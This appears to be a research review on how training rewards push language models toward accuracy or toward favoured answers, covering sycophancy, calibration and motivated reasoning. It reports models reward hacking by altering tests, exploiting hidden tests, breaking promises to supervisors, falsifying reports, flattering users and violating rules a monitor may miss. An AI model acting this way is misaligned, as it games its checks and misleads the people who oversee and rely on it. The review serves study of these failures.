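Memorised answers may not explain every such gain. According to *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), a prompt can draw out useful behaviour that a model already has, and some random updates then strengthen it. The truth-reversal test avoids this problem because it depends on how the grader assigns rewards, not on how well the model performs afterwards.

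In imitation training, the signal is a set of example texts, and the model becomes more likely to produce text like them. If developers keep only examples with correct answers, the answer the signal favours depends on what is true. If the examples come from a model told to defend one view, the signal favours that view whether or not it is true. But the examples usually include reasoning as well as answers, and training on the reasoning can have a different effect from training on the answers.

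In *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels*, Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues gave a model coding problems with a prompt that encouraged it to cheat on the tests, kept only the honest solutions, and trained models on these without the prompt. Some of the trained models cheated more than before. In about half of the training examples, the reasoning mentioned a test case, and in about a third it included a stated intention to pass the tests. Models that had cheated a lot before the training cheated less after it, but still more than after ordinary training.

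### Preference labels and safety policies

To make a preference label, a person compares two responses and picks the better one. Developers usually train a reward model on many such choices and use its scores as the reward. If a rater knows that 391 isn't prime, her label can favour the response that says so. If she doesn't know and doesn't check, she may pick the more persuasive response regardless of which one is correct. Even if she knows the answer, she may prefer a response that makes the user feel supported.

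Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, measured how often reward models score agreement higher than correction. They used questions in which a user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first answer. For each question, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, the agreeing responses had the higher average score.

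Shapira and colleagues then had a model write several responses to each question and kept only the one with the highest score. Choosing from more responses made agreement with the user's mistake more common on questions where the scores favoured agreement, and less common on the others. Preference labels therefore don't always encourage agreement. Shapira and colleagues suggest that some raters favour agreement because they share the user's misconception. If so, the problem should be worst when the same person writes the question and rates the answers, but they haven't tested this.

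A grader that applies a safety policy can also give either kind of signal. Suppose the policy allows a model to explain which medicines are dangerous with alcohol but not how to poison someone. One grader works out what the policy requires for each request and rewards responses that match. Another rewards a refusal whenever the request mentions poison, even when a parent is asking about a child who has swallowed bleach.

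Even the first grader rewards accuracy only about what the policy requires. If the policy prescribes one answer to a disputed factual question, the same reward encourages an accurate reading of the policy but is directional about the fact. The truth-reversal test therefore gives a clear result only after one specifies whether the truth being reversed is about the policy or about the fact.

### How a reward changes the probabilities

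The difference between the two kinds of signal can be worked out for a standard form of reward training, in which the model loses reward for drifting away from its starting point. The aim is to maximise

$$\text{average reward} - \beta \times \text{KL divergence from the starting model}$$

The KL divergence measures how far the new probabilities have moved from the old ones, and β sets how much that movement costs. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, explain that without the penalty, the best solution puts all the probability on the highest-scoring output. With the penalty, the best solution is

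$$\text{new probability} \propto \text{old probability} \times \exp\left(\frac{\text{reward}}{\beta}\right)$$

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short derivation. At the optimum, moving a little probability from one output to another can't improve the objective. Apart from a constant, the net benefit of giving an output more probability is its reward minus β times the logarithm of the ratio of its new probability to its old one. This net benefit must therefore be the same for every output, which gives the formula. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces the same form to statistical physics and control theory.

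Suppose a model answers A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3, β is 0.5 and the reward is 1. A rewarded answer then has its odds multiplied by exp(2), or about 7.4. If B always earns the reward, its new probability is

$$\frac{0.3 \times 7.4}{0.3 \times 7.4 + 0.7} \approx 0.76$$

The table shows how often the model would be right.

| What earns the reward | Right when A is correct | Right when B is correct |
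|---|---|---|
| Nothing (before training) | 70% | 30% |
| Always B | 24% | 76% |
| Whichever is correct | 95% | 76% |

Korbak and colleagues note that the formula has the same structure as Bayes' rule, with the starting model as the prior and the reward in place of evidence. A reward that always goes to B therefore acts like the wish that multiplied a reader's odds by a constant *k*. It shifts the model toward B as much as would evidence that is 7.4 times as likely under B as under A, even though nobody has learned anything about B.

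A preference label might reward both correctness and agreement with the user. Suppose A is correct, the user believes B, and the model initially answers A 70% of the time. A correct answer earns a reward of 1. If agreeing earns 0.5, training raises the probability of A to 86%, compared with 95% if agreeing earned nothing. If agreeing earns 1.5, training lowers the probability of A to 46%, even though the correct answer is still rewarded.

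The 95% figure also holds only if the model can distinguish questions where A is correct from questions where B is. If it can't, and A is correct on 70% of the questions, rewarding correct answers raises the probability of A to about 84% on every question, including those where B is correct. The model would look biased towards A, but the cause would be missing knowledge, as in an ordinary reasoning error.

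These figures describe an ideal result, which real training only approximates because it uses a limited number of attempts and changes the answers to many questions at once.

### When the two signals coincide

If B is correct in every training example, rewarding the correct answer is the same as rewarding B. The algorithm makes the same adjustments to the model, and B's probability rises to 0.76, whether the developers meant to encourage accuracy or to encourage B.

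Safety training could easily fail to distinguish a grader that reads the policy carefully from one that always rewards refusal. If every request in the training set is harmful, the two give identical scores. Adding requests that the model should answer would make their scores differ. But if only 5% of the requests are like this, the graders still agree on the other 95%, and a model that refuses everything loses very little reward.

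Further training on the original examples would not show which rule the model had learned. Developers would have to test it on harmless requests, and even then its answers would depend on how it generalised, because neither grader had scored similar requests.

### Objections to the comparison

Some people would object that language models have no desires, so nothing in them can correspond to a goal. One reply is that a system has beliefs and desires if treating it as a rational agent that has them predicts its actions well enough, a philosophical view discussed in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026). The study tested this for beliefs and found that the probabilities models state are fairly good measures of their beliefs, especially in more capable models, but it didn't show the same for desires.

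In *Motivation in Large Language Models*, Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) asked five models to rate from 0 to 100 how motivated they were to do various tasks. In separate sessions, the models tended to choose the tasks they had rated higher and did those tasks somewhat better. Promising a model $1,000 raised its ratings, but motivating prompts didn't reliably improve its work. Telling a model that a task was meaningless made its work worse.

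Nahum and colleagues conclude that the models behave as if they have motivation, without claiming that they experience anything. But models learn from human writing which tasks people find dull, so even a system that wanted nothing would give counting to a billion a low rating and do it poorly. A safer reply to the objection is that the truth-reversal test classifies the grader's rewards, so the classification holds even if models have no desires.

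A more damaging objection is that the same signal can produce very different dispositions. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* considers a coding model that earns rewards for passing tests and for pleasing a reward model. The coding model might come to seek reward itself, or some distant aim that it can reach only by scoring well in training. It might also acquire narrower drives, such as passing tests in one setting and flattering the user in another. All of these could earn the highest possible reward, but *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* points out that they could lead to very different behaviour after training.

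Puria (2026), in *Puria's Shortform*, describes a framework in which a high reward strengthens both a behaviour and whichever motivation produced it. A reward for correct answers could therefore strengthen an interest in solving the problem or in satisfying the grader. The second is reward-seeking, which *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) tried to measure during the training of OpenAI's o3 model.

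Turner still doubts that reward will usually become a model's main aim, and cites an experiment in which models altered their own reward function in only 8 of 33,000 trials. But since 2022, Turner has come to think direct reward-seeking is more likely, partly because language models learn about rewards from text before reward training begins.

Payments to people have a similar problem, since someone paid for correct answers about politics may think harder or may try to guess what the researchers believe. Calling a training signal accuracy-like therefore describes the pressure it puts on the model while the grader is scoring, and doesn't predict that the model will favor true answers when the grader is absent or wrong.

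Human bias may also help people manage emotions that models lack. Believing that a striped patch was harmless eased people's dread of a shock. A model rewarded for answering B gets the reward for its output, whatever it represents internally about the question. It is closer to a defence lawyer, or a survey participant answering to show support for her party, than to someone hoping that a lump is harmless. This is a good reason not to assume that a directional reward changes a model's beliefs.

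But some features of human bias can be explained without emotion. People were less biased when the patterns were clearer, and the formula predicts something similar for models. In the example, always rewarding B raised its probability by 46 percentage points. If the model had started 99.9% sure of A, the same reward would have raised the probability of B by less than one percentage point. Shapira and colleagues likewise calculate that training hardly increases agreement with a user's mistake when the starting model almost never agrees.

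The resemblance ends when the reward is strong enough, because the formula has no equivalent of the limit that Engelmann and colleagues proposed for human self-deception. With β at 0.05 instead of 0.5, the model that initially gave A a probability of 99.9% would end up answering B almost every time.

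## Rewards for correct answers in reasoning models

Much of reasoning models' skill in mathematics and programming comes from training with verifiable rewards, which a model receives when an automatic check marks its output correct. Suppose a model has to add up the prime numbers below 20, which total 77. It writes eight solutions, each with its own reasoning and final answer. A program gives a solution a reward of 1 if its answer is 77 and 0 otherwise. Two solutions get a reward of 1, and the other six get 0 because they count 1 as a prime and answer 78.

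Many developers then use an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization, which compares each reward with the group's average. The average here is 0.25, so the correct solutions are 0.75 above it and the wrong ones 0.25 below. The algorithm makes the model more likely to produce the text of the correct solutions, including their reasoning, and less likely to produce the text of the wrong ones. After many rounds on many problems, the model should rarely count 1 as a prime.

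Rewarding correct answers is the closest match to an accuracy goal among the common training signals, since the reward depends on what is true. The reward doesn't prescribe a method, so the model can learn to use whatever tends to work. People who want to be accurate may still trust a bad method, whereas this training strengthens methods that have produced correct answers.

But training can strengthen a method only if the model tries it. If all eight solutions are wrong, none scores above the average and the model learns nothing from the problem. In *Learning to Solve Hard Problems in RL for LLMs*, Noukhovitch (2026) trained a small version of the Olmo 3 model on mathematics and tracked its performance on 30 competition questions. Its average score rose, mostly because it became more reliable on questions it could already solve some of the time. After training, it still could not solve most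 of the questions it had failed in all 32 attempts beforehand.

The students in Nairobi had a similar difficulty, since a bonus couldn't give them a method they had never learned. A model in training has one advantage over them, because it works through thousands of problems and can learn a method on an easy one, then use it later on a harder one.

### What the check leaves out

A solution that leaves out 3 and 7 but includes 1 and 9 as primes also adds up to 77. It gets the full reward, so training reinforces its mistakes along with its answer. Such coincidences are rare when the answer is a number, but bad reasoning will often reach the right answer to a yes-or-no question by luck.

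The check doesn't require the reasoning to be readable either. In *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, Koller (2026) proved that training with verifiable rewards allows the language of the reasoning to drift without limit towards strange and seemingly meaningless text, while imitation training does not. In experiments, the drift appeared when models were learning reasoning tasks that nobody could get the starting model to do. Koller also proved that developers can't limit the drift without limiting the reward the model can expect. On the newest and hardest tasks, readers may therefore learn least from the reasoning about why a model gave its answer.

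Models can also exploit weaknesses in the check, as one did when it listed labels instead of finding a rule on a logic benchmark. They look for such weaknesses after training too. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* describes an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. In its intermediate submissions, the model included exploits that revealed information about the hidden tests.

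### Guessing and stated confidence

If a correct answer scores 1 and anything else scores 0, a model that is 30% sure of an answer scores 0.3 on average by guessing and 0 by saying "I don't know". Guessing still scores higher on average when the model is only 1% sure. More generally, Kalai and colleagues (2025) prove in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that under any right-or-wrong grading that gives no credit for "I don't know", some answer always has at least as high an expected score as admitting ignorance.

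A model that guesses in this way picks whichever answer is most likely to be correct, so it isn't showing directional bias. But a reader can't tell the guess from an answer the model is sure of, because the model isn't rewarded for distinguishing them.

The tests that developers use to compare finished models usually have the same flaw. Kalai and colleagues reviewed the evaluations on popular leaderboards and found that only WildBench gave any credit for expressing uncertainty, and it gave very little. They also point out that many evaluations use language models as judges, which sometimes accept long wrong answers. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists eight widely cited tests that give no credit for uncertainty, including GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and SWE-bench, which tests programming.

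An obvious remedy is to give partial credit for "I don't know", as Bullock and colleagues did when they paid survey participants to admit ignorance. With a credit of 0.5, guessing gives a model a higher expected score only if it is more than 50% sure of its answer. This may work well in a test, but it could do harm in training. Early on, a model might solve a hard problem once in twenty attempts. It would get a higher average reward by always declining to answer, and if it learned to do so, the training algorithm would have no correct solutions to reinforce.

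Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, avoid this problem by having the model always answer, but also state how confident it is. Their reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared error of the stated confidence. If the model's true chance of being right is *p* and it states *q*, it earns on average

$$p - \left[p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2\right] = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

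For any answer, the model maximizes its average reward by stating its true chance of being right, which makes the last term zero. The average reward is then *p*², which is highest when the model chooses the answer most likely to be correct. The table shows the average reward for a model that is 30% sure of its best guess.

| What the model does | Reward for correct answers only | Reward minus squared error |
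|---|---|---|
| Gives its best guess and claims 100% confidence | 0.30 | −0.40 |
| Gives its best guess and states 30% confidence | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| Gives an answer it knows is wrong and states 0% confidence | 0 | 0 |

The bottom row matters because a model can be perfectly calibrated about an answer it knows is wrong, so a reward for calibration alone would make deliberate mistakes attractive. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains why the penalty also needs an upper limit. The logarithmic score, another standard penalty for misplaced confidence, has none. If Damani and colleagues had used it, a model that was 30% sure and said so would have earned −0.31 on average, less than the 0 for a deliberate mistake. Answering wrongly on purpose would have earned more unless the model was more than about 65% sure.

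Damani and colleagues tested their reward on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. They trained it on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from different paragraphs, and removed some of the needed paragraphs so that the model often had to answer with incomplete information. They grouped its answers by stated confidence and measured the average gap between that confidence and the share of answers that were correct. This gap, called the calibration error, is 0 when the model is right as often as its stated confidence implies.

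| Training | Correct on HotpotQA | Calibration error on HotpotQA | Correct on six other tests | Calibration error on six other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for correct answers | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| The same, with a second model estimating confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Reward minus squared error | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

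The model rewarded only for correct answers got 37% of the HotpotQA questions wrong and had a calibration error of 0.37, which is what one would expect if it reported complete certainty every time. Training had made the model more accurate, but its stated confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones.

The squared-error penalty nearly eliminated this overconfidence on HotpotQA with little or no loss of accuracy. On mathematics problems, it reduced the calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10. The improvement carried over only partly to unfamiliar tests, where the calibration error was 0.21. On those tests, the method was only slightly better than training a second model to estimate confidence, but it takes less computing because it needs only one model.

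The penalty also can't correct a faulty answer key. If the checker accepts a wrong answer, the model gets the highest reward by giving that answer and stating high confidence in it. The stated confidence then estimates the probability that the checker will accept the answer, which matches the probability that the answer is right only when the checker is reliable.

### Whether longer reasoning removes bias

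People who were offered a large bonus spent longer on each problem. Developers can similarly have a trained model spend more computation on a problem by letting it write more reasoning, having it check its work, or sampling several answers and combining them. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) reports that this extra computation can substantially improve reasoning and sometimes lets a small model outperform a much larger one. But with the methods tested in *s1* (2025), accuracy eventually levelled off, or the researchers could no longer get the model to reason for longer.

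More computation can raise a model's average accuracy without reducing its bias. For example, taking the majority answer from several attempts removes random mistakes but strengthens any tendency the attempts share. Suppose a question has two possible answers and a model gives the right one 60% of the time. The majority of eleven independent attempts will be right about 75% of the time. But if the question contains a misleading detail that lowers the accuracy of each attempt to 40%, the majority will be right only about 25% of the time.

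A single longer chain of reasoning could do better, because the model might notice the misleading detail. But the model could also find more misleading details to think about. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) describes tasks designed to make models less accurate the longer they reasoned. Some were simple counting questions surrounded by irrelevant information, which distracted Anthropic's Claude models more the longer they reasoned. OpenAI's models resisted the distractions but relied too much on how a problem was framed.

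In another task, models predicted students' grades from facts about their lives. The task closely resembled Tetlock and Boettger's experiment, in which people who expected to justify their predictions relied too much on irrelevant facts about Robert. When the models reasoned more, they gave less weight to how much the students studied and more to facts that sounded relevant but predicted grades less well, such as sleep and stress. Showing the models examples of other students with their grades largely corrected this.

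The researchers chose these tasks because longer reasoning did harm on them, so the results don't show how often it does harm in ordinary use. The results also come from 2025 models, and newer models may handle the same distractions better. More generally, a model may write more when a problem is hard, so a fair test has to vary the amount of reasoning on the same problem.

There is also some evidence that reasoning can help a model detect its own uncertainty. Damani and colleagues trained their model to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence level, and they suggest this is one reason its calibration partly carried over to new tests. They also suggest other reasons, such as that the confidence estimates had to keep adapting as the model improved.

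As with people, longer reasoning doesn't reliably help when a model makes the ordinary error of treating the wrong facts as relevant. If the model has instead learned to justify one favoured answer, extra reasoning might only lengthen the justification.

### Aiming at the truth or at the grader

Rewards for correct answers can give a model the goal of solving the problem or of satisfying the grader. Researchers can tell which goal a model has only in cases where the two conflict.

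*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a July 2026 study by Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI, created such conflicts by changing what models believed about the grader. The researchers did not simply describe the grader in the prompt, because capable models tend to recognise such statements as a test. One model chose what users wanted, but its stated reason was that graders would reward this.

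The researchers instead trained copies of a model on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards one style of code and OpenAI leaders who prefer another, while a second copy's documents swapped these preferences. The documents never showed a model acting on the preferences, so the copies couldn't imitate what they had read. If both copies write code in the style their grader prefers, the model is reward-seeking, at least on that task.

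Giving the grader and OpenAI's leaders opposite preferences turned out to be important. In early trials, the documents described only one party's preferences. A model trained to please the leaders read that European law required a certain style, inferred that the leaders would want it to obey the law, and adopted the style. A model that serves users could likewise adopt the grader's style because it assumes users want that style too.

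This design has the same advantage as randomly assigning people to Team Spain or Team Greece. The copies start out identical, so any difference in their behaviour must come from the documents. To check the method, the researchers also applied it to three models they had trained to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leaders respectively. The method identified the right party in nearly every case, but on three of the four tests the model trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader.

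Højmark and colleagues then studied four versions saved at different points in a training run for OpenAI's o3. The run aimed at capabilities and included no safety training, so these weren't the versions that OpenAI released. Across 14 coding tests, the later versions followed the grader's preferences more than the earlier ones, whether those preferences conflicted with what users wanted, what OpenAI's leaders wanted or what a fictional European law required. Behavior in conflicts that didn't involve the grader changed much less. If the later versions had just been better at absorbing documents, they should have responded more strongly in those conflicts too.

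The rise was clear on short programming exercises and on a test about keeping promises, but results on two other tests were mixed. The preference for the grader over users probably shrank when the task combined programming with a moral dilemma.

Because the choice of code style is harmless, the researchers also tested a conflict between honesty and finishing a task. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but it could complete its assignment only by using that tool. The table shows how often copies of an early and a late version of the model broke the promise.

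| Version | Grader rewards finishing the task, leaders want honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leaders want the task finished | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before it saw any documents, so learning that the grader rewarded finishing the task changed little. Learning that it rewarded honesty, however, made the model keep its promise almost every time. In one example, a copy of the late version recalled that OpenAI's leaders considered any broken commitment a failure. It then reasoned that the grader would run tests on the code, made the promise and broke it. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, showed a similar change between the early and late versions.

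The method also identified models known to exploit their graders. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had rewarded two models for passing tests of their code, and both had learned to alter the tests. On short exercises, gpt-oss-120b's average shift towards the grader's preferred style was 33 percentage points in the original version and 86 in the version that had learned to cheat. For Kimi K2.5, the shift rose only from 2 points to 15. Redwood's staff had separately had the impression that gpt-oss-120b became reward-seeking more readily than Kimi K2.5.

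These results are good evidence that training with rewards can make a model's behaviour depend more on its beliefs about the grader. They are weaker evidence about whether models aim at the truth, because the tests involved code style and promises, not factual questions. In a case closer to a factual question, a user asked for a random odd number, the prompt revealed a grader that rewarded even ones, and a late version of the model answered 4. The researchers picked this example by hand, so it shows only that such behaviour can occur. A model that seeks reward may still be accurate nearly all the time if its grader is, but it is likely to share the grader's mistakes.

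Awareness of a grader sometimes has milder effects. A reader in the online discussion of *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* quotes Anthropic's report on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which describes internal signals suggesting that the model often expected to be graded in some coding environments, even when its written reasoning didn't mention it. Suppressing these signals mostly reduced habits of style and presentation that graders reward, and didn't lead to any egregious increase in misbehaviour.

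### An attempt on Olmo 3

The evidence from o3 comes from a single training run, and outsiders can't examine the saved versions. The blogger vigji therefore tried the method on Olmo 3, for which the research institute Ai2 has published versions from before and after training with verifiable rewards. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) reports that the effect did not appear.

Olmo 3 may not have learned to seek reward. OpenAI's run was probably much larger and may have included more coding tasks with visible tests, where thinking about the grader helps a model earn reward. Chances to cheat may also matter, since both of Redwood's models became more sensitive to the grader after training in which they could pass by cheating. If Olmo 3 had fewer such chances in training, it would have gained less by seeking reward.

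Olmo models do not seem inherently incapable of such behaviour. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes a small Olmo model that learned to exploit its rewards in a different training setup. *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of Olmo 3* reports that Olmo 3.1, which differs from Olmo 3 only in about three extra weeks of training with verifiable rewards, remarks roughly twice as often that it may be taking a test. But a model can recognise a test without changing its behaviour to please whoever set it.

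The measurement could also be at fault. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training recipe many times before the method worked reliably, and they warn that finding no effect in a new model may only mean the setup was poor. Models sometimes answered direct questions about the invented preferences correctly but didn't recall them while writing code. Olmo 3 might also fail to connect the documents' descriptions of a grader with whatever it learned about its own training.

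Testing Olmo 3 after deliberately training it to please its grader would help to separate these explanations. If the method failed to detect reward-seeking even then, the negative result for the original model would be weak evidence. If it succeeded, researchers could look for what differed between the two training runs. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) offers a way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common, which could be used to compare training with a reliable checker and training with one that is easy to fool.

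## Rewards and instructions that favour one answer in language models

Rewarding a model for a particular answer, correct or not, makes it give that answer more often. The effect on its reasoning is less obvious. The model might weigh the options as fairly as before and then give the rewarded answer, which would be simple obedience. Or its reasoning might become one-sided, as a person's can when she hopes for a particular conclusion.

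### Choosing now or later

In *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, published in October 2025, Nikolaus Howe and Micah Carroll looked for such changes in Llama 3 8B, a small open model. Some of their questions offered a choice between a benefit now and a larger one later, and others between a guaranteed, middling outcome and a gamble that could turn out better or worse. They trained a separate copy of the model to recommend each option: now, later, safe or risky. The gamble was sometimes worth more on average than the guaranteed outcome and sometimes less, but the reward was directional because it did not depend on this difference.

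The model wrote 16 responses to each question, each with reasoning followed by an answer. A response scored 1 if it recommended the favoured option and 0 otherwise, with a small penalty for bad formatting. The content of the reasoning did not affect the score. Training made responses like the highest-scoring one more likely and responses like the lowest-scoring one less likely.

Howe and Carroll then gave each copy about 60 new questions, along with written principles that favoured the opposite option. For example, the copy trained to choose "now" got principles that favoured waiting. As training went on, every copy followed its principles less, and its reasoning increasingly distorted them to support the option it had learned to recommend. In one response, the model misread a principle about being helpful as support for taking the immediate benefit, then played down a principle about creating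 value on the grounds that "I may not even need it in a year".

To measure this, Howe and Carroll had another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, score the reasoning from 1 (fully genuine) to 5 (fully motivated). The average score rose steadily over training. As a check, one of the two researchers scored 50 responses from the copy trained to choose "now". The human and model scores matched in 27 cases and differed by at most one point in 46. In one case, one score was 1 and the other was 5.

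Despite this agreement, the scores may reflect more than the quality of the reasoning. A judge who can see the principles may mark an argument down just because its conclusion violates them. Measured motivated reasoning rose almost exactly as compliance fell, which is as consistent with the judge scoring the conclusion as with the judge scoring the reasoning.

The prompt also asked the model which answer it believed was right before it went through the principles. The model may therefore have been defending an answer it had just given, like the participants in Tetlock's experiments who rated policies before writing down their thoughts. Howe and Carroll reply that the model could see the principles when it gave its first answer. But someone who has read the principles can still commit to an answer too early, so this only partly answers the objection.

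The researchers' extra test is better evidence. They dropped the request for an initial answer and told the models to follow the principles rigorously. The models complied more often on average, but in most settings compliance still fell over training and motivated reasoning still rose, though less smoothly. Asking for an answer first seems to strengthen the effect but isn't its only cause.

The reward is enough to explain which option the models chose. It explains their arguments less well, because a model could have written that the principles favoured waiting and still recommended "now". But the main prompt required the model to discuss each principle, and training had rewarded only text that ended in "now". According to Kunda, people give up a conclusion they can't justify. This training imposed no such limit, because a weak argument earned the same reward as a good one.

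Howe and Carroll ran each experiment once, on one small model, and every training example rewarded the same tendency. They doubt that a leading developer would train on data like this, and they don't know what would happen if only 5% of the examples were bad. They also found that one-sided reasoning can lead a small monitoring model to approve an answer it would otherwise have rejected.

### How reward can shape reasoning that nobody scores

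Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, explains such results through incentives. The main case is an agent that earns a reward for completing a task and loses reward if an imperfect monitor catches it breaking a safety rule. Suppose the task earns 10, the penalty for getting caught is 20 and the monitor catches 30% of violations. If the agent can complete the task only by breaking the rule, breaking it earns 4 on average and respecting it earns nothing. Training can then favour treating the rule as an obstacle instead of as evidence of what the developers wanted.

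Baum argues that a similar analysis explains why reward can favour motivated reasoning even when the reward doesn't directly depend on the reasoning. Suppose, for example, that a model is choosing between $100 now and $150 in a year. Half the time, its reasoning compares both options, and it then chooses the $100 in 20% of cases. The other half of the time, its reasoning covers only the advantages of having money now, and it then chooses the $100 in 90% of cases.

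A grader that rewards choosing the $100 and never reads the reasoning will still give the balanced reasoning an average reward of 0.2 and the one-sided reasoning 0.9. If the reward multiplies the odds of the favoured answer by 7.4, as in the earlier example with answers A and B, the model will reason as follows after training:

| Reasoning | Share of responses before | Share after | Chooses $100 before | Chooses $100 after |
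|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighs both options | 50% | 25% | 20% | 65% |
| Considers only the advantages of money now | 50% | 75% | 90% | 99% |

The model has become more obedient, because it now usually chooses the $100 even when it weighs both options. Its reasoning has also become more biased, because it weighs both options half as often.

The example also suggests checking a real model's written reasoning as well as its final answers. If only the answers have shifted, the model may be reasoning as well as before and then disregarding the result. If it has stopped mentioning the advantages of waiting, the bias has affected its reasoning, or at least the part it writes down.

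### Learning to rationalise by imitation

A model can also learn motivated reasoning without receiving any rewards itself. In *Motivated reasoning can transfer through supervised distillation*, Koghuashvili (2026) started with a version of the small open model Qwen3.5-9B that had learned to favour gambles and sometimes rationalised its choices. Koghuashvili then trained other copies of Qwen3.5-9B, the students, on this teacher's reasoning and answers, and trained further students on the original model's responses for comparison.

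Each teacher produced three sets of examples. The first had dilemmas that allowed either option, the second had dilemmas with a rule requiring the guaranteed option, and the third had 90% everyday tasks and 10% dilemmas with that rule. Koghuashvili reports that students of the gambling teacher also became motivated reasoners, and that this could happen even when no answer in their training examples would have broken a rule.

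Those students had seen no excuses for breaking a rule, so they can't simply have copied the ones they gave. They may have learned the teacher's preference for gambling, or its one-sided arguments for it, and then made up excuses when a rule prohibited it. That would go beyond imitating particular answers, although it could still begin as a learned preference for one option.

The effect also appeared in a Gemma model and in a DeepSeek model based on Llama. Some traits pass from a teacher model to a student model only when both start from the same weights, but motivated reasoning apparently doesn't require this.

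Deleting bad examples before training may not prevent this. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) found that such filtering often works surprisingly poorly. They studied a version of Google's Gemini that had been trained to imitate a teacher model's responses. It had picked up odd traits, including confusion about the date and a tendency to blackmail people in a highly contrived test, and these two traits came largely from the teacher. For some small sets of prompts, having a different teacher write the responses removed the trait, but deleting the prompts didn't. They didn't study motivated reasoning, so their results are a reason for caution and not a direct test.

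### Agreeing with the user

If raters tend to prefer responses that agree with them, training on their preference labels teaches a model to tell users what they want to hear, a tendency known as sycophancy. Shapira and colleagues found that reward models often score agreement above correction, which is one way sycophancy can begin.

The early evidence dates from 2023 and 2024. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Wei and colleagues and by Sharma and colleagues showing that models change their answers to suit users even when a question has an objective answer. Other researchers found in 2023 that models' explanations often left out what had influenced their answers. According to Howe and Carroll, work by Chen and colleagues in 2025 suggested that training models to reason doesn't reliably fix this.

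Researchers now often study the problem by giving a model a multiple-choice question with a hint, such as a statement that someone thinks the answer is C. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) describe models that switch to the suggested answer and write a justification that never mentions the hint. The researchers could predict this behaviour from measurements of the model's internal activity before it had written any reasoning.

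The prediction could work by detecting that the model is uncertain, since an uncertain model is easier to influence. The answer might then still depend on the reasoning, so the prediction alone does not show that the model had chosen its answer before the reasoning began.

Guo and colleagues measured how far hints shift a model's answers to questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. They attributed each hint to a professor, a friend or a dog. In three families of open models, a hint raised the log-odds of the suggested answer by a roughly constant amount on average, which means it multiplied the odds by about the same factor whatever they had been before. If that factor were 4, an answer with a probability of 10% would rise to 31%, and one with a probability of 50% would rise to 80%. A directional reward has the same mathematical effect in the exponential formula, as does a wish that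 multiplies a person's odds.

Following a professor's hint may be sensible, because professors are often right, so it is hard to tell bias from a reasonable belief about the source. Attributing the hint to a dog helps to separate the two, because no sensible prior belief makes a dog's opinion good evidence about law or chemistry. Yet one small model wrote, "I must trust the Dog's intuition." Models were also easily swayed on largely the same questions for all three sources. The shift persisted even when the prompt described the source as inaccurate or warned the model not to trust it.

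This is good evidence that the models were giving hints too much weight, but weaker evidence that they were trying to please the user. Mentioning any answer may make a model more likely to give it, much as an arbitrary number affected the Nairobi students' estimates. That would be an ordinary reasoning error. Researchers could test this by having the user hope that the dog is wrong. A model trying to please the user would then be less likely to give the dog's answer.

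Agreement with a user can also be simple obedience. A model might reason correctly that the answer is B but answer C because the user believes C. If it instead accepted a mistaken argument for C, its reasoning would be biased. The answer may be the same in both cases, so counting how often models agree with users can't distinguish them.

In *Fragile Thoughts*, Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) inserted faulty steps into the reasoning of 13 models working on mathematics problems. Sycophantic steps lowered small models' accuracy by about 10%, while mathematical errors lowered it by 50% to 60%. Both had less effect on larger models. A model can therefore calculate correctly after a sycophantic remark, at least in mathematics, where it can still work out the answer. The experiment didn't measure how often models write such remarks unprompted.

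### Business objectives

A prompt can also favour one conclusion without further training. In *The Profit Alignment Problem*, Eric So (2026) asked eight reasoning models to act as a financial assistant at a fictional maker of cleaning products. In each of 3,600 trials, a model read a company document with an ambiguous warning sign and an expert's reassuring explanation of it. In one document, 7 of 12 near-accidents had happened on a shift that accounted for only 20% of working hours. The safety manager's explanation was that this shift was especially diligent about reporting problems.

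One version of the prompt gave no objective. A second told the model that its main objective was to maximise profit, but that good judgement meant neither raising routine matters nor missing serious risks. A third, "balanced" version also described the consequences of both mistakes. No version told the model to play down danger. A panel of three models, one of which was also among the eight being tested, then judged whether each response had accepted the reassuring explanation without raising the concern.

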